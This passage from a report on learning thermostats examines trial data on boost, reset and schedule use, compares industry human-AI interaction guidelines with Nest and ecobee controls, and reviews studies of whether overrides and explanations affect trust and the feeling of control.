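| Temperature changes on the settings page | No such page | 6.4 (7.4) | 2.5 (3.0) |
| Schedule changes | 18.2 (14.8) | 47.8 (51.3) | 21.8 (19.4) |
| Spent from the £100 | £55 (£22) | £55 (£33) | £30 (£15) |
| Demand response | 36% (19%) | 34% (17%) | 47% (24%) |

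Households used the boost button about two to four times a week. The manual group's 36.7 home-page changes probably include slider movements, since its sliders were on that page, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. Alan puts demand response, the reduction in energy use during peak hours, at 38% across the trial.

Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the three groups. With ten households in each group and such large differences within groups, their tests could have detected only a very large effect. The indirect group averaged 6.9 more boosts than the direct group, but the data are compatible with anything from one or two fewer boosts to about 15 more. The difference in spending comes closest to significance, and a rough calculation from the rounded figures puts it almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold. The direct group's extra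 retired members and differences in insulation could each explain some of that difference. The trial can't show that one design makes people boost more, reset less or spend less.

The schedule got more use than boost in all three groups, and in the direct group it got more than everything else combined. Users filled it in by touching hourly slots, and the algorithm did not learn from it. One woman changed it most days because it was easy to reach. If she expected to be out until five, she set the heating to come on at four. Another woman noticed that energy was cheaper before seven in the morning, so she moved the start of her heating from 6:45 to 6:00 and turned it off at seven. The house stayed warm until the family left.

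Both women had a learning version and were giving it useful information about their routines and their response to prices, but in a place where it couldn't learn from them. The averages may exaggerate how often this happened, because it isn't clear whether touching three slots counted as one change or three.

### Did boosting replace resetting?

The direct group made almost one slider change for every boost, while the indirect group made nearly six boosts for every change on the settings page. If people had boosted to avoid resetting, slider changes should have been rare, but they were fairly rare only in the indirect group.

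If each recorded change was a separate save, the average household in the direct group reset its thermostat every four or five days. It made only 13.3 temperature changes on the home page over the month, so the algorithm would have had about two to learn from between resets. In the one-number Bayesian model, the starting estimate counts as much as four requests, so a learner of that kind restarted this often would mostly follow the temperatures people had set with the sliders.

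The number of resets may have been lower, however. Alan's thesis has the same usage table as the paper, including the label "Setpoint Changes from Settings Page", and no separate count of resets. If the software recorded every slider movement, it would have counted three changes when someone moved three sliders and saved once, which caused only one reset. It might also have counted a change when someone moved a slider but backed out at the warning.

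Households also varied widely around these averages. In the direct group, the standard deviation for slider changes is larger than the mean, so a few households probably made most of the changes. One man in that group said his household had looked at the price bands when the thermostat arrived, made some decisions and not gone back to them. They went back to the schedule instead, probably every day.

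Other participants said they found their limit by trial and error and then left the sliders alone. Many of the resets may therefore have happened in the first few days, when there was little to erase. Monthly totals can't distinguish first-week resets, which are part of setting up a thermostat, from fourth-week resets, which suggest that the learning has gone wrong.

The interviews are weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion than they first appear. In their findings, Alan and colleagues report that people boosted in exceptional situations instead of changing the temperatures on the sliders. They interpret this as a choice not to reset what the thermostat had learned only in the discussion. The man they quote on exceptional use pressed boost when it was "really cold in the mornings", but he had the manual version, which learned nothing. The manual group also boosted most often on average,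 so people evidently want a quick hour of heat whether or not there is a learned model to protect.

The other person quoted on boosting did have a learning version, the indirect one. She liked to press the button when the price fell to 5 pence: "yes, put the heating on, boost it!" Alan and colleagues also count this as an exceptional situation and call it a rebound effect, meaning that people use more energy when it gets cheaper. But wanting a warmer house when energy is cheap is a lasting preference, the kind SmartThermo was meant to learn. Using boost gave the algorithm no evidence of that preference, whereas pressing plus and saving would have.

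None of the people quoted said they chose boost to stop the thermostat from learning, but the trial shows that people will use a one-press temporary override several times a week, even when they have a schedule, temperature buttons and sliders. Alan recommends that learning thermostats offer a temporary override so that people don't have to reset their preferences. The team had argued for easy overrides after earlier trials of an agent that switched electricity tariffs. The recommendation is sensible because a boost doesn't erase what the system has learned, but the usage figures don't test it. A trial with a separate reset button, where moving a slider didn't erase the history, would show how often people wanted to erase anything.

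### What people thought the buttons did

Users pressed a button labelled "save and learn" to save a new temperature on a learning version. Most of them knew that the thermostat was learning, although three said they had never thought about what it was learning. Most of those who had an opinion correctly thought it was matching the temperatures they chose to the price of energy. The table of past entries seemed to help them work this out. Saving a slider change emptied that table, so a household that corrected the thermostat this way also lost the best explanation of how it worked.

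Some people thought instead that the thermostat was learning the times and days when they changed the temperature, much as a Nest does. This mistake was more common in the indirect group, where two of the people who made it were computer science PhD students. An antiques dealer in the direct group, by contrast, described the learning accurately. None of the people who made the mistake had heard of the Nest or any other smart thermostat.

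Alan and colleagues suggest that people understand a learning system better when they see directly what it does with each input. In the direct version, every press updated the model and the screen displayed the result. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't say how many people in each group were mistaken, and at most 20 of the interviewed households had a learning version.

The mistake was also reasonable. Prices rose in the late afternoon and fell at night on most days, so a thermostat that responded only to price would have changed the temperature at about the same times. Households would have found this hard to tell apart from a learned schedule.

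Seeing the algorithm at work also had a disadvantage. Alan gives an example in which the thermostat is set to 18.5°C and the user presses plus. The algorithm treats this as a request for 19°C and raises its estimate to 18.7°C, but the display rounds that to 18.5°C, so the press seems to have had no effect. A second press counts as a request for 19.5°C and raises the estimate to 18.9°C, which the display shows as 19°C.

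Most people in the direct group noticed that they sometimes had to press several times, but none said it was because of the learning. The antiques dealer could explain what the thermostat learned, but she didn't connect it with needing "four presses per half degree or something". She saw the estimated monthly cost change with each press, so she decided the buttons must work in tenths of a degree.

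On the indirect version, the 60-minute countdown confused users. Most believed the old setting would return after an hour, which would make the plus button seem temporary, like boost, despite the words "save and learn". They might then press it for a guest without expecting any effect on later days, although the algorithm learns from the request. If users can't tell which of two buttons has a lasting effect, their choice is weak evidence of whether the occasion was unusual.

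Alan and colleagues propose that the thermostat could send regular messages stating what it has learned. A message such as "You now get 20°C when energy costs 10 pence" would have corrected people's beliefs about times of day and the countdown, if they had read it.

### A model that knew only the price

Everyone interviewed was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and most said they felt in control. In the University of Southampton's *Smart thermostat puts energy money saving at household fingertips* (2016), Alan says people were ready to accept a four-degree reduction to save money. They kept the savings in cash and knew the arrangement would end after a month, so they may have put up with more than they would over a whole winter.

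Only two people, both in the direct group, complained about the temperatures the thermostat learned to set. The antiques dealer sometimes came home to a house that was far too warm. She worked out that the thermostat must have linked the current price with a preference for warmth, and said, "Hell no. It's too hot!" She understood the system better than most, which helped her explain the problem but didn't prevent it.

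The second complaint came from the woman who had moved her heating to six in the morning. She didn't want the house so warm at night, and would have accepted a degree or two less when the price was high. She also wanted the thermostat "to let me decide more and not decide for me all the time".

The daily pattern of prices explains her difficulty. For the user in the earlier example, the best temperature is 21°C less one degree for every 10 pence. The thermostat would set the temperature to 18.8°C at five in the afternoon, when the price is 22 pence, and to 20°C late in the evening, when it is 10 pence. Unless the schedule switched the boiler off, the house would be warmer at bedtime than when the family came home.

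Neither control the trial tested could have solved that problem. Boost only adds heat, and a reset would have restarted the same kind of model with new temperatures. The sliders had no setting for the time of day, so lowering the temperature for cheap hours would have cooled the house at night but also during any cheap hours in the morning. Only the schedule dealt with time, and it could turn the heating off but not down.

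People in all three groups said price was only one of the things they considered. They wanted more heat in cold weather and when they were sitting still or taking a shower, and less when they were cooking or out. Some asked for a thermostat that could learn when they were at home.

A thermostat can also surprise people when it follows rules they set themselves. A woman with the manual version found her house "freezing cold" and assumed the heating had broken. She checked the tablet, saw that the price had reached 35 pence and raised the temperature for the most expensive hours. She could find the cause and correct it in one step, and she lost no learned history because the manual version had none.

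One man said he was happy for the thermostat to take over as long as it was "very straightforward for me to override". He too had the manual version, so the thermostat was only applying temperatures he had chosen himself.

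## What do human-AI interaction guidelines ask for, and do current thermostats meet them?

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 guidelines for products that use AI, eight of which apply to overrides and resets. One guideline is that a product should tell people how their actions will affect what it does later. By this standard, the indirect version of SmartThermo had a design fault, because most people who used it thought that pressing plus changed the temperature for only an hour, when it also changed what the thermostat had learned. The newest Nest meets four of the eight guidelines if its owner has chosen "Suggestions", but only two if it changes the schedule automatically.

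### How Microsoft made its guidelines

The team collected 168 recommendations from design articles, research papers, and companies including Microsoft. Three members grouped them into 35 concepts. The team then cut the list to 20 by removing concepts that were too vague to design for, such as "build trust", that suited only one kind of product, or that had nothing to do with AI.

Eleven team members tested the 20 draft guidelines by each spending an hour looking for places where an AI product followed or broke them. They covered 13 products and features, including email filters and a navigation system. Several members confused "allow efficient correction" with "allow coarse controls" because they counted changing a setting as a way to correct a mistake. The team therefore added the word "global" to the guideline on controls. Thermostat owners, few of whom have the team's background in usability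 research, face the same distinction when they choose between turning up the heat and editing the schedule.

The team also dropped a guideline to "be especially conservative in the beginning", which it considered important in designing the model but did not find in any of the 13 interfaces. Nest thermostats do the opposite and learn fastest in their first week.

After merging some guidelines and splitting others, the team had 18. It then recruited 49 people who worked in or studied interface design and assigned each of them one of 20 popular products, such as a music recommender or a voice assistant. They looked for examples of every guideline. Once the team had removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained:

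| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| The product followed the guideline | 313 |
| The product broke it | 277 |
| In between | 89 |
| The guideline did not apply | 106 |

Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine revised guidelines. They preferred the new wording for all but the one on granular feedback.

None of the 20 products was a thermostat. The closest were probably the two activity trackers, which also work from sensors, but participants found no examples, good or bad, of cautious adaptation in either. One participant remarked that this guideline was hard to assess in a single session. It would be even harder to assess for a thermostat that takes a week to produce its first schedule.

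### What the guidelines would require of a thermostat

The table applies the eight guidelines to a learning thermostat. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because Amershi and colleagues wrote the guidelines for AI products in general.

| Guideline | What it asks for | What a thermostat would need |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient dismissal | An easy way to dismiss or ignore unwanted services | A quick way to refuse or cancel a change the thermostat makes |
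| Efficient correction | An easy way to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong | A way to fix the wrong schedule entry or preference, as well as the temperature now |
| Learning from behaviour | Personalisation based on what people do over time | A model that changes when people keep making the same adjustment |
| Cautious adaptation | Few disruptive changes | Small changes to the schedule, or approval before large ones |
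| Granular feedback | A way to express preferences during ordinary use | A way to mark one adjustment as an exception or as a lasting wish |
| Consequences of actions | Immediate information on how an action affects later behaviour | A message, when somebody presses a button, about whether it affects later days |
| Global controls | Settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves | Switches for the learning and for the use of motion sensors or phone location |
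| Notice of changes | News of added or updated capabilities | An announcement when a software update changes how the thermostat learns |

Users need more than an override to correct what a system has learned. A participant who tested an activity tracker complained that users could delete a wrong step count but not change it. A thermostat has a similar fault if its owner can erase everything it has learned but cannot adjust one preference.

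The guideline on notifying users about changes covers changes to what the system can do, not each decision it makes. It would have called for a notice about Nest Labs' redesigned algorithm of 2014, but not about a thermostat's new setting of 19°C at 7 a.m. The guidelines on consequences and cautious adaptation do both give reasons to mention the new setting.

Many products lacked global controls, and participants found far more violations than good examples. One participant cited an email filter that users could only turn on or off. Another objected that a music service gave users no way to stop it tracking what they listened to, at least while they were building a playlist. A comparable thermostat control would let users stop it learning while a guest is staying.

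### Where the guidelines conflict

Learning from behaviour can conflict with adapting cautiously. One participant had been looking at tennis balls on a shopping site and clicked on a single camera, after which all the recommendations changed to electronics. A new thermostat would also be adapting too fast if it changed its schedule because of a guest's short stay. Another participant used a navigation app that never learned to avoid the motorway, however often the driver rejected that route. A thermostat would have the same problem if it never adjusted its schedule for a user who boosted the heating every day.

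The guidelines don't specify how fast a system should learn. In the one-number Bayesian model, the designer sets the speed by choosing the error variance, and could cite one of the two guidelines to defend a fast setting or the other to defend a slow one.

Making suggestions easy to dismiss conflicts with collecting useful feedback. Rejecting a suggested schedule with one tap is quick, but it doesn't show whether the temperature was wrong, the time was wrong or the household was simply busy. Asking for a reason would help the model but slow the dismissal. In an extreme case, SmartThermo's boost took one press and gave the system nothing to learn from. A participant who tested a photo organiser noted that no message confirmed whether the product would learn from a dismissal. Google likewise doesn't say whether Nest thermostats learn from suggestions that owners reject.

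Amershi and colleagues give a different example, in which a system that learns through a complex model may be unable to show people what their actions will do. This is less of a problem for heating, because a model that averages requests can give its new estimate exactly. With a neural network, the effect of one press on next Tuesday might be hard to predict.

Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* says designers will often have to weigh its 18 guidelines against one another and shouldn't use them as a simple checklist.

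### What Google and Apple add

None of the 18 guidelines mentions a reset. The guideline on efficient correction comes close because it includes recovering from errors. So does the guideline on global controls, which incorporates an earlier proposal for a "private mode". A product could satisfy both without letting users erase what it has learned.

Google's guidance does call for a reset. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), written by a Google group that studies how people use AI, draws on academic research and on input from outside experts and over a hundred people on Google's product teams. Its chapter *Feedback + Control* advises designers to let people erase or update their earlier choices, or return the model to its default, non-personalised version. It also advises them to consider whether users' needs are likely to change in a way that would require a reset. A new baby or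 a new job would change a household's needs in this way.

The chapter is more specific than Microsoft's guidelines about explaining consequences. It compares messages that a running app could show after a user gives feedback. "Thanks for your feedback" doesn't mention any change, while "Your next run recommendation won't include hills" specifies what will change and roughly when. A thermostat could similarly display "22°C until 10 p.m. Tomorrow stays the same."

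Google PAIR also warns about buttons that change what people see without changing the model. Someone who presses "show less of this" may expect the system to learn, and feel let down when it doesn't. The couple who boost their heating every morning for the baby could be let down in the same way. PAIR suggests giving ambiguous actions less influence on the model, which a designer could do by counting a boost as weak evidence.

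Apple's *Corrections* advises designers to make corrections last so that people don't have to repeat them, but this advice suits photos better than heating. In its example, someone fixes a badly cropped photo, and the correction applies to that photo permanently. A thermostat correction has no such obvious limit, because turning up the heat on Monday evening could apply to that evening, every Monday or the whole winter. Apple also advises designers to learn from corrections only "when it makes sense", and to check first that doing so will improve the results, but leaves them to judge when that is the case.

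Apple's *Explicit feedback* has advice that better suits a guest's visit. It recommends labels that describe what an option will do, such as "Mute politics for a week", which is the closest example to exception flagging in the three companies' advice. A thermostat button labelled "Warmer this week only" would show the family when the change ends and signal to the system that it is temporary.

Apple's guidance, *Machine learning*, recommends giving priority to recent behaviour and combining several signals, because a single action is a poor guide to what someone wants. It also advises explaining suggestions by what people did rather than what they supposedly feel, such as "Because you've read nonfiction" instead of "Because you love nonfiction". Google's sample message for the Nest, "We noticed you like it a little warmer", goes against this advice. A message such as "You turned the heating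 up on three evenings" would follow it.

Apple's guidance mentions shared devices only as a reason to hold back sensitive recommendations. It doesn't help a designer decide whose temperature preferences a shared thermostat should learn.

Microsoft, Google and Apple base their guidelines on different kinds of evidence. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 113 from Google and 59 from Apple. Only Microsoft had explained in detail how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. Apple gave no references or data. Google PAIR cites research but also relies on dozens of internal user studies whose details it keeps private.

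### How current thermostats compare

Wright and colleagues called many of the guidelines aspirational and wanted research on how closely companies follow them. The table below is a small comparison based on the makers' instructions for the fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat and for ecobee's holds and Schedule Assistant, which proposes a new schedule when a household's routine changes.

| Guideline | Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen) | ecobee |
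|---|---|---|
| Efficient dismissal | Met in "Suggestions"; partly met in "Automatic" | Met: owners can put off a proposed schedule |
| Efficient correction | Partly met: owners can edit schedule entries, but can only erase learned preferences all together | Met: owners can change a proposed schedule |
| Learning from behaviour | Met | Partly met: ecobee doesn't say whether overrides count |
| Cautious adaptation | Met in "Suggestions"; partly met in "Automatic" | Met: the owner decides whether to accept a new schedule |
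| Granular feedback | Partly met: no documented way to mark an exception | Partly met: owners respond to a whole schedule |
| Consequences of actions | Partly met: a message says that the thermostat is learning | Partly met: owners see a new schedule before accepting it |
| Global controls | Met: automatic changes, suggestions or neither | Partly met: owners choose how holds end |
| Notice of new capabilities | Not documented | Not assessed |

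How well the Nest meets the guidelines depends heavily on whether Smart Schedule is set to "Automatic" or "Suggestions". According to Google, Smart Schedule learns from temperature adjustments, but it can also use the owner's phone location or the thermostat's motion sensor to move the time of a scheduled sleep temperature and add energy-saving Eco temperatures. In "Automatic", an entry can therefore appear in the schedule even if nobody touched the thermostat, while "Suggestions" requests approval first.

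Because an ecobee thermostat asks before changing the schedule, a household that ignores its notifications keeps an outdated one. The caution that helps the thermostat meet one guideline therefore makes it worse at meeting another, learning from behaviour.

The Nest's learning message partly conveys the consequences of a press, because it tells people that the thermostat is learning from it. Google doesn't say that the message names the days or temperatures the press might affect. If it doesn't, someone turning up the heat for a guest would know that the thermostat was learning, but not whether it would raise the temperature only that evening or every evening.

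The Nest is weakest on correction, because the only documented way to correct one learned preference is to reset all of them. In the Google Home app this takes eight taps, from "Home" through "Climate" and four more screens to "Reset Smart Schedule learning" and then "Yes". A long route is sensible for an irreversible action, but it is a slow way to fix one bedtime temperature. The Nest therefore only partly meets the standard in Google's own guidebook, since it offers a reset but no documented way to erase a single preference.

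Global controls count as "met" because the participants in Microsoft's study accepted fairly little. One was satisfied with "a few options to adjust my preferences" for directions. But Google's instructions for Smart Schedule don't explain whether an owner can let it keep learning from adjustments without using the phone's location.

These verdicts are based on instructions, which can show that a control exists but not that people find or understand it. Two of the guidelines call for efficiency, and the only way to judge that is to watch people use the thermostat.

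### Do people prefer products that follow the guidelines?

Microsoft's guidelines are based on expert consensus and some testing. Testers found 277 violations in popular products, which showed that the guidelines were relevant to those products, but they didn't measure whether the violations made anyone worse off. Amershi and colleagues left "build trust" out of the guidelines and instead chose specific features they thought were likely to contribute to trust, so they assumed the link between each feature and trust. Google PAIR also asserts, without testing any particular control, that people are more likely to trust a system when they have the right level of control over it.

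Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked users about the guidelines in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Two of the four researchers had helped to write the guidelines. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which analyses the same data further, describes 18 experiments, one for each guideline, with 1,043 participants. Each person read two short descriptions of an AI product in random order, one following the guideline and one breaking it. For a thermostat, the pair might describe one device that asks before changing the week's schedule and one that doesn't. Some participants read about an AI that worked well, and others about one that worked less well.

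AI quality substantially changed the effect of following a guideline in only one experiment, the one on learning from behaviour. It made no substantial difference for the other guidelines, including efficient correction and global controls, although one might expect correction to matter much more when a product is often wrong.

This result is tentative. Each of the 18 experiments had about 58 people, divided between the two levels of quality, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. With that many experiments, one could also stand out by chance.

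Asking people to rate product descriptions works less well for thermostats than for products whose mistakes people see at once. Participants compared two descriptions side by side, but a household has one thermostat and nothing to compare it with. Participants also knew what each product did, unlike the Nest owners who hadn't noticed their thermostats' mistakes. The ratings can show that people like the idea of a control, but not whether they would find it when they needed it.

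Companies and researchers have since turned to generative AI and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Google's *People-centered AI* presents an updated version of the guidebook for teams working on generative products, and Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) links to separate interface guidelines for generative AI. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* still lists the original 18 and calls them "evidence-based best practices".

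*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) offers a new set of 14 principles for agents. The researchers drew 15 candidates from a review of 106 papers, compared them with earlier guidelines, including Microsoft's, and dropped one that concerned the design process instead of the agent's behaviour. They then applied the rest to nine existing agents to see whether the principles revealed problems. As in Microsoft's original study, specialists did the judging, so whether users do better with an agent that follows the principles remains to be tested.

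## Do override and reset controls preserve trust and the feeling of control?

In home trials of energy automation, most people felt in control as long as they could override the system, even if they seldom did. Every participant had some way to override it, so the trials can't show how people would have felt without one. It is less certain whether an override also makes people trust the system, and trust helps a household only if the system is trustworthy.

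### What have researchers measured?

Studies of control and trust often mix four things:

- Use is how often people press a button, edit a schedule or hand a decision to the system. Software can log it.
- Perceived control is how far people feel that they decide what the system does. Researchers have to ask them.
- Trust is how far people expect the system to act well on their behalf. Researchers usually ask about this too.
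- Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well the system performs. To measure it, researchers need to know how often the system was right as well as how much people relied on it.

How often people use the override may not show whether they trust the system or feel in control. If the heating is always right, they may never touch the override and still feel entirely in control. Constant use, such as turning the heating down every night, may mean they don't trust the system at all. The Nest owner in Arizona whose air conditioning cooled an empty house at weekends relied on the system too much.

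Three trials tested a working system in people's homes. Alan studied the Tariff Agent, a program that chose a household's electricity tariff each day. Ten people used the first version for about two weeks (the thesis gives both 12 and 14 days), and twelve used the second for six weeks. Each participant started with a budget of £30 or £80. Alan deducted the cost of their electricity at the chosen tariff and gave them the rest as a shopping voucher.

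*Designing the user experience of a spatiotemporal automated home heating system* (Kruusimägi, 2017) describes a trial in three flats from February to July 2015. The system learned when people used each room and what temperatures they liked, and turned on electric heaters ahead of the times it predicted people would use a room. People could change any room's temperature in a phone app.

The third trial, in Virginia in the summer of 2014, offered suggestions instead of automatic changes. For *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues interviewed 36 households that had received a Nest. For 13 of them, a system called ThermoCoach recorded when people were home and then emailed three new schedules to choose from. The other households programmed the Nest by hand or used its automatic features.

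In two studies from City, University of London, people responded to smart heating without feeling its effects. In *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, Skrebe and Stumpf (2017) took 14 people through five imagined situations and sketched possible controls with them. In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues tested explanations on 60 people in simulated situations.

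| Study | Use | Perceived control | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan (Tariff Agent) | Logs of settings, replies and corrections | Interviews | Interviews |
| Kruusimägi | App logs | Ratings from 1 to 7, and interviews | Interviews |
| Yang and colleagues (ThermoCoach) | Schedules that people adopted | Interviews | Interviews |
| Skrebe and Stumpf | What people said they would do | Discussion of imagined situations | Discussion of imagined situations |
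| Stumpf and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Ratings after each situation |

None of the five measured calibrated trust directly, although the Tariff Agent's logs allow a rough estimate.

### Do people have to use a control to feel in control?

The Tariff Agent let people decide how much to delegate, and change their minds at any time. It had three settings:

- On "suggestion-only", the agent sent a text message proposing a new tariff and waited for the answer "Yes".
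- On "semi-autonomous", it switched the tariff and sent a text to say so.
- On "fully autonomous", it switched the tariff without sending a text about the change.

Everybody started on the suggestion-only setting. Five of the ten people in the first trial and four of the twelve in the second moved to semi-autonomous, and nobody chose full autonomy. Both of these settings changed tariffs automatically, but only semi-autonomous sent a text message about it, so these nine people were willing to let the agent decide but wanted to be told. One of them, a busy manager, said that with the text "I know and I feel in control actually". She mostly left the agent on automatic, yet described the tariff changes as something she did herself.

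Similarly, the three households in Kruusimägi's trial rarely used a setting that told the heating they would be away, but all of them said it was important. They liked it mainly because the heating would definitely stay off while they were out. One man said that telling the system they were out gave him and his partner a feeling of control.

ThermoCoach let households choose a schedule by emailing them their current one beside three alternatives, each with an estimated saving of 5, 7 or 10% and a predicted change in comfort. Eight of the 13 households adopted a new schedule, and some edited it first. Several people said having options gave them a sense of control. A woman who had been having hot flashes "vetoed" the new schedules because they would have made the nights warmer.

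These interviews don't show that suggestions preserve the feeling of control better than automatic changes do. The researchers asked only the 13 households about the suggestions and had no rating of perceived control to compare across the groups. The participants were also highly educated and mostly keen to save energy.

Kruusimägi collected ratings of how much control people felt, which averaged 4.3 on a scale from 1 (no control) to 7 (complete control). Ratings were slightly higher when the system was heating according to its own plan, so Kruusimägi concluded that automation doesn't by itself reduce the feeling of control. People lost that feeling when the heating did something they didn't expect.

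That conclusion depends on people knowing what the system was doing, and they knew little. The researcher didn't tell them until the last interview that a computer had also been making decisions. Before then, one couple had described the heating as simply following their commands. People are unlikely to feel they have lost control to an automatic system they don't know about.

The ratings also came at unrepresentative moments. Nearly all of the more than 400 responses were given just after someone changed a temperature, so there is almost no record of how people felt when they left the heating alone. A low rating could mean several things. One woman felt little control because her flat was warm enough without the heaters and she wasn't doing anything with them. A man noticed that he had been giving low scores out of habit. Another woman gave a low score when the heating came on unexpectedly,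 and thought she might have been hoping that the vote would have an immediate effect.

### How often should a system ask?

People who want to hear about a system's decisions may still not open a message about every one. Kruusimägi's system, which came close to sending that many, sent 3,059 notifications, and people opened 1.8% of them, or about 55. Some notifications asked how warm people felt, and others asked whether to heat a room where the system hadn't predicted anyone would be. People answered the question about heating a room only 38 times, and 84% of those answers rejected the system's proposal.

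Some of the heating system's questions also revealed unnecessary information about people in the home. One woman received a notification at work when her partner went into the bathroom at half past ten, so she knew he had just got up.

The Tariff Agent texted people a daily report, and they liked it. In the second trial they could switch to a report every three days, every five days or weekly, but all 12 kept the daily one. The reports told them what they had spent and saved, and most needed no answer. ThermoCoach emailed its suggestions only once, after about six weeks of observation, and more than half of the households acted on them. Two households said they were too busy to deal with the email, and one of these didn't remember receiving it.

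Skrebe and Stumpf studied when people would want to be involved. Most participants said they would ignore small differences in temperature or let the system deal with them. They wanted to step in when they expected to be uncomfortable or when the heating did something surprising. When the system delayed the heating without telling them at the time, six were disappointed and five became interested in opting out.

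Overall, this favours systems that briefly report what they have done and ask the user only about lasting changes. Answering a question about whether to heat the bathroom right now takes about as much effort as answering one about every weekday morning this winter, but the first answer matters much less.

### Does the chance to adjust a system make people trust it?

The best-known experiments on this question concern forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) note that people often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, participants with a financial incentive to forecast well chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed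 better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes.

The experiments suggest that a household may accept automatic heating more readily if it can adjust the setpoint even a little. But choosing an algorithm shows only that people will use it. They can choose it while still doubting it, because being able to modify its forecasts gives them some protection against its mistakes. The forecasters also performed better because this option made them more likely to choose an algorithm that was usually more accurate than they were, an advantage that a thermostat doesn't have when it has learned the wrong preference.

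Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to the wide use of services such as Netflix and Google Search. This preference is compatible with reluctance to rely on algorithms if people accept an algorithm until they see it fail. An override would then matter most after the first visible mistake.

The Tariff Agent predicted that a household would use as much electricity tomorrow as it had yesterday, which is a poor guess before a washing day or a weekend away. In the second trial, its predictions led to the best tariff 65% of the time. People could type in their own forecast, and all but one did so at least once. They made 110 corrections, and 85 (77%) led to the best tariff. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people probably made corrections on days when they knew their plans, but the difference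 suggests that people had information that the agent lacked.

Most participants blamed themselves when the agent chose badly. One said a mistake was her fault because she hadn't told the system her plans had changed. Another said, "I started trusting the machine more than I trusted myself". Alan concludes that people take responsibility for bad outcomes when they can adjust how much they delegate. The trials had no comparison group without adjustable autonomy, so they don't establish that it caused the self-blame. Some participants were recruited through personal contacts and may have been more forgiving than customers would be.

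Users who blame themselves for a bad result may seem to trust the system, but they have little reason to report the result, so a fault can go unnoticed. The agent was wrong about one day in three, largely because of a crude forecasting method Alan had chosen. Several people thought it was learning their habits, and one believed it had probably become more accurate as it gathered data, but it used only the previous day's consumption. Their trust rested partly on an ability the agent didn't have.

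Other participants seem to have judged the agent more accurately. One said that it was right every other day and that he would probably make the same mistakes himself. He slightly underestimated the agent but was roughly right in comparing it to himself, since the tariffs people ended up with were the best ones 61% of the time.

In the second trial, participants accepted only 38% of the 139 changes the agent proposed by text. This understates how often they accepted its suggestions, because the agent didn't text about 49 changes that somebody had already accepted on the website. Including these raises the acceptance rate to about 54%. Some refusals were probably sensible rather than signs of distrust, because an agent that copies the previous day is most likely to propose a change after an unusual day, which is a poor guide to the next. To tell whether participants trusted the agent as much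 as it deserved, we would need to know how often the rejected suggestions were wrong.

ThermoCoach gave people less information to judge it by. One man chose the schedule that promised a 10% saving but said he wouldn't believe in the saving until he saw figures for his own home. Yang and colleagues list this as a shortcoming of the system because it lowered trust. But his doubt was reasonable, since ThermoCoach never showed him whether the saving had happened. They propose a report comparing the actual saving with the estimate, which would raise trust if the estimates were good and lower it if they were bad. An override can't correct trust in this way, because it changes the temperature without showing how well the system has been working.

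### Can an explanation replace an override?

Some researchers want people to override less. Stumpf and colleagues worked on hybrid heat pumps, which can switch between electricity and gas. A heat pump warms a house slowly, so it has to start early, and turning the thermostat up doesn't make it faster. The system may also heat early or late to avoid times of high demand on the electricity network. Someone used to a gas boiler can easily mistake this for a fault and override the system. If the person is wrong and the system is right, an explanation should work better than repeated overrides.

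The designs from this work still let users intervene. When the heating started early, a message showed how long heating would take and which factors the system had considered, such as the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Buttons below the message let users accept it, see a graph or edit the schedule.

The team then divided 60 people into four groups of 15. One group saw no explanations, and the other three saw text, graphs or both. Explanations, particularly in text, improved people's actual understanding of what the heating was doing, but the type of explanation had no effect on trust. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between any two groups only if it was large, about one standard deviation.

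Trust was closely related to how well people thought they understood the system, with a correlation of 0.61, but not to how well they actually understood it. People who feel informed by an explanation could therefore trust the system more without having better grounds for that trust. The team didn't test the premise that people who understand and trust the heating will leave it alone, because they measured neither overriding nor perceived control. They thought control would be very difficult to study in a laboratory, where the room doesn't get warmer or colder.

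Skrebe and Stumpf asked 14 participants what they would do in imagined situations. In one, they woke at five on a weekday morning in a warm room, and the system explained that it was preheating the house for the next scheduled period, which usually took two hours. Nine still tried to stop it by lowering the target temperature, because they wanted a cooler bedroom. In another, the system heated the house early to avoid a peak in demand. All the participants accepted this once they saw the benefit.

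The two explanations described much the same action, but the second gave a reason that participants cared about. It also came in the last of the five situations, when they may have been used to the idea of preheating. Payment complicated some of the other answers. When the system delayed the heating and offered money off the bill, several people saw no need to intervene, but another participant was annoyed that it had "taken the control away and then offered £5".

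An explanation can replace an override when the user lacks information. Someone who thinks the boiler has come on by mistake at half past five may be content to learn that the house will be warm at seven. But someone who can't sleep in a warm bedroom needs a way to tell the system to do something different. One participant's solution was to turn down the bedroom radiator and let the rest of the house warm up, which was better than either accepting or cancelling the preheating.

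When the system has learned a wrong preference, an explanation can show the owner what to correct, but the owner still needs a control to correct it.

Too much explanation can also mislead. Kruusimägi tested four interfaces on ten people and asked them why the heating was behaving as it was. The interface with the fullest explanations led to the most correct answers but also the most incorrect ones, apparently because people assumed the system had more information than it did.

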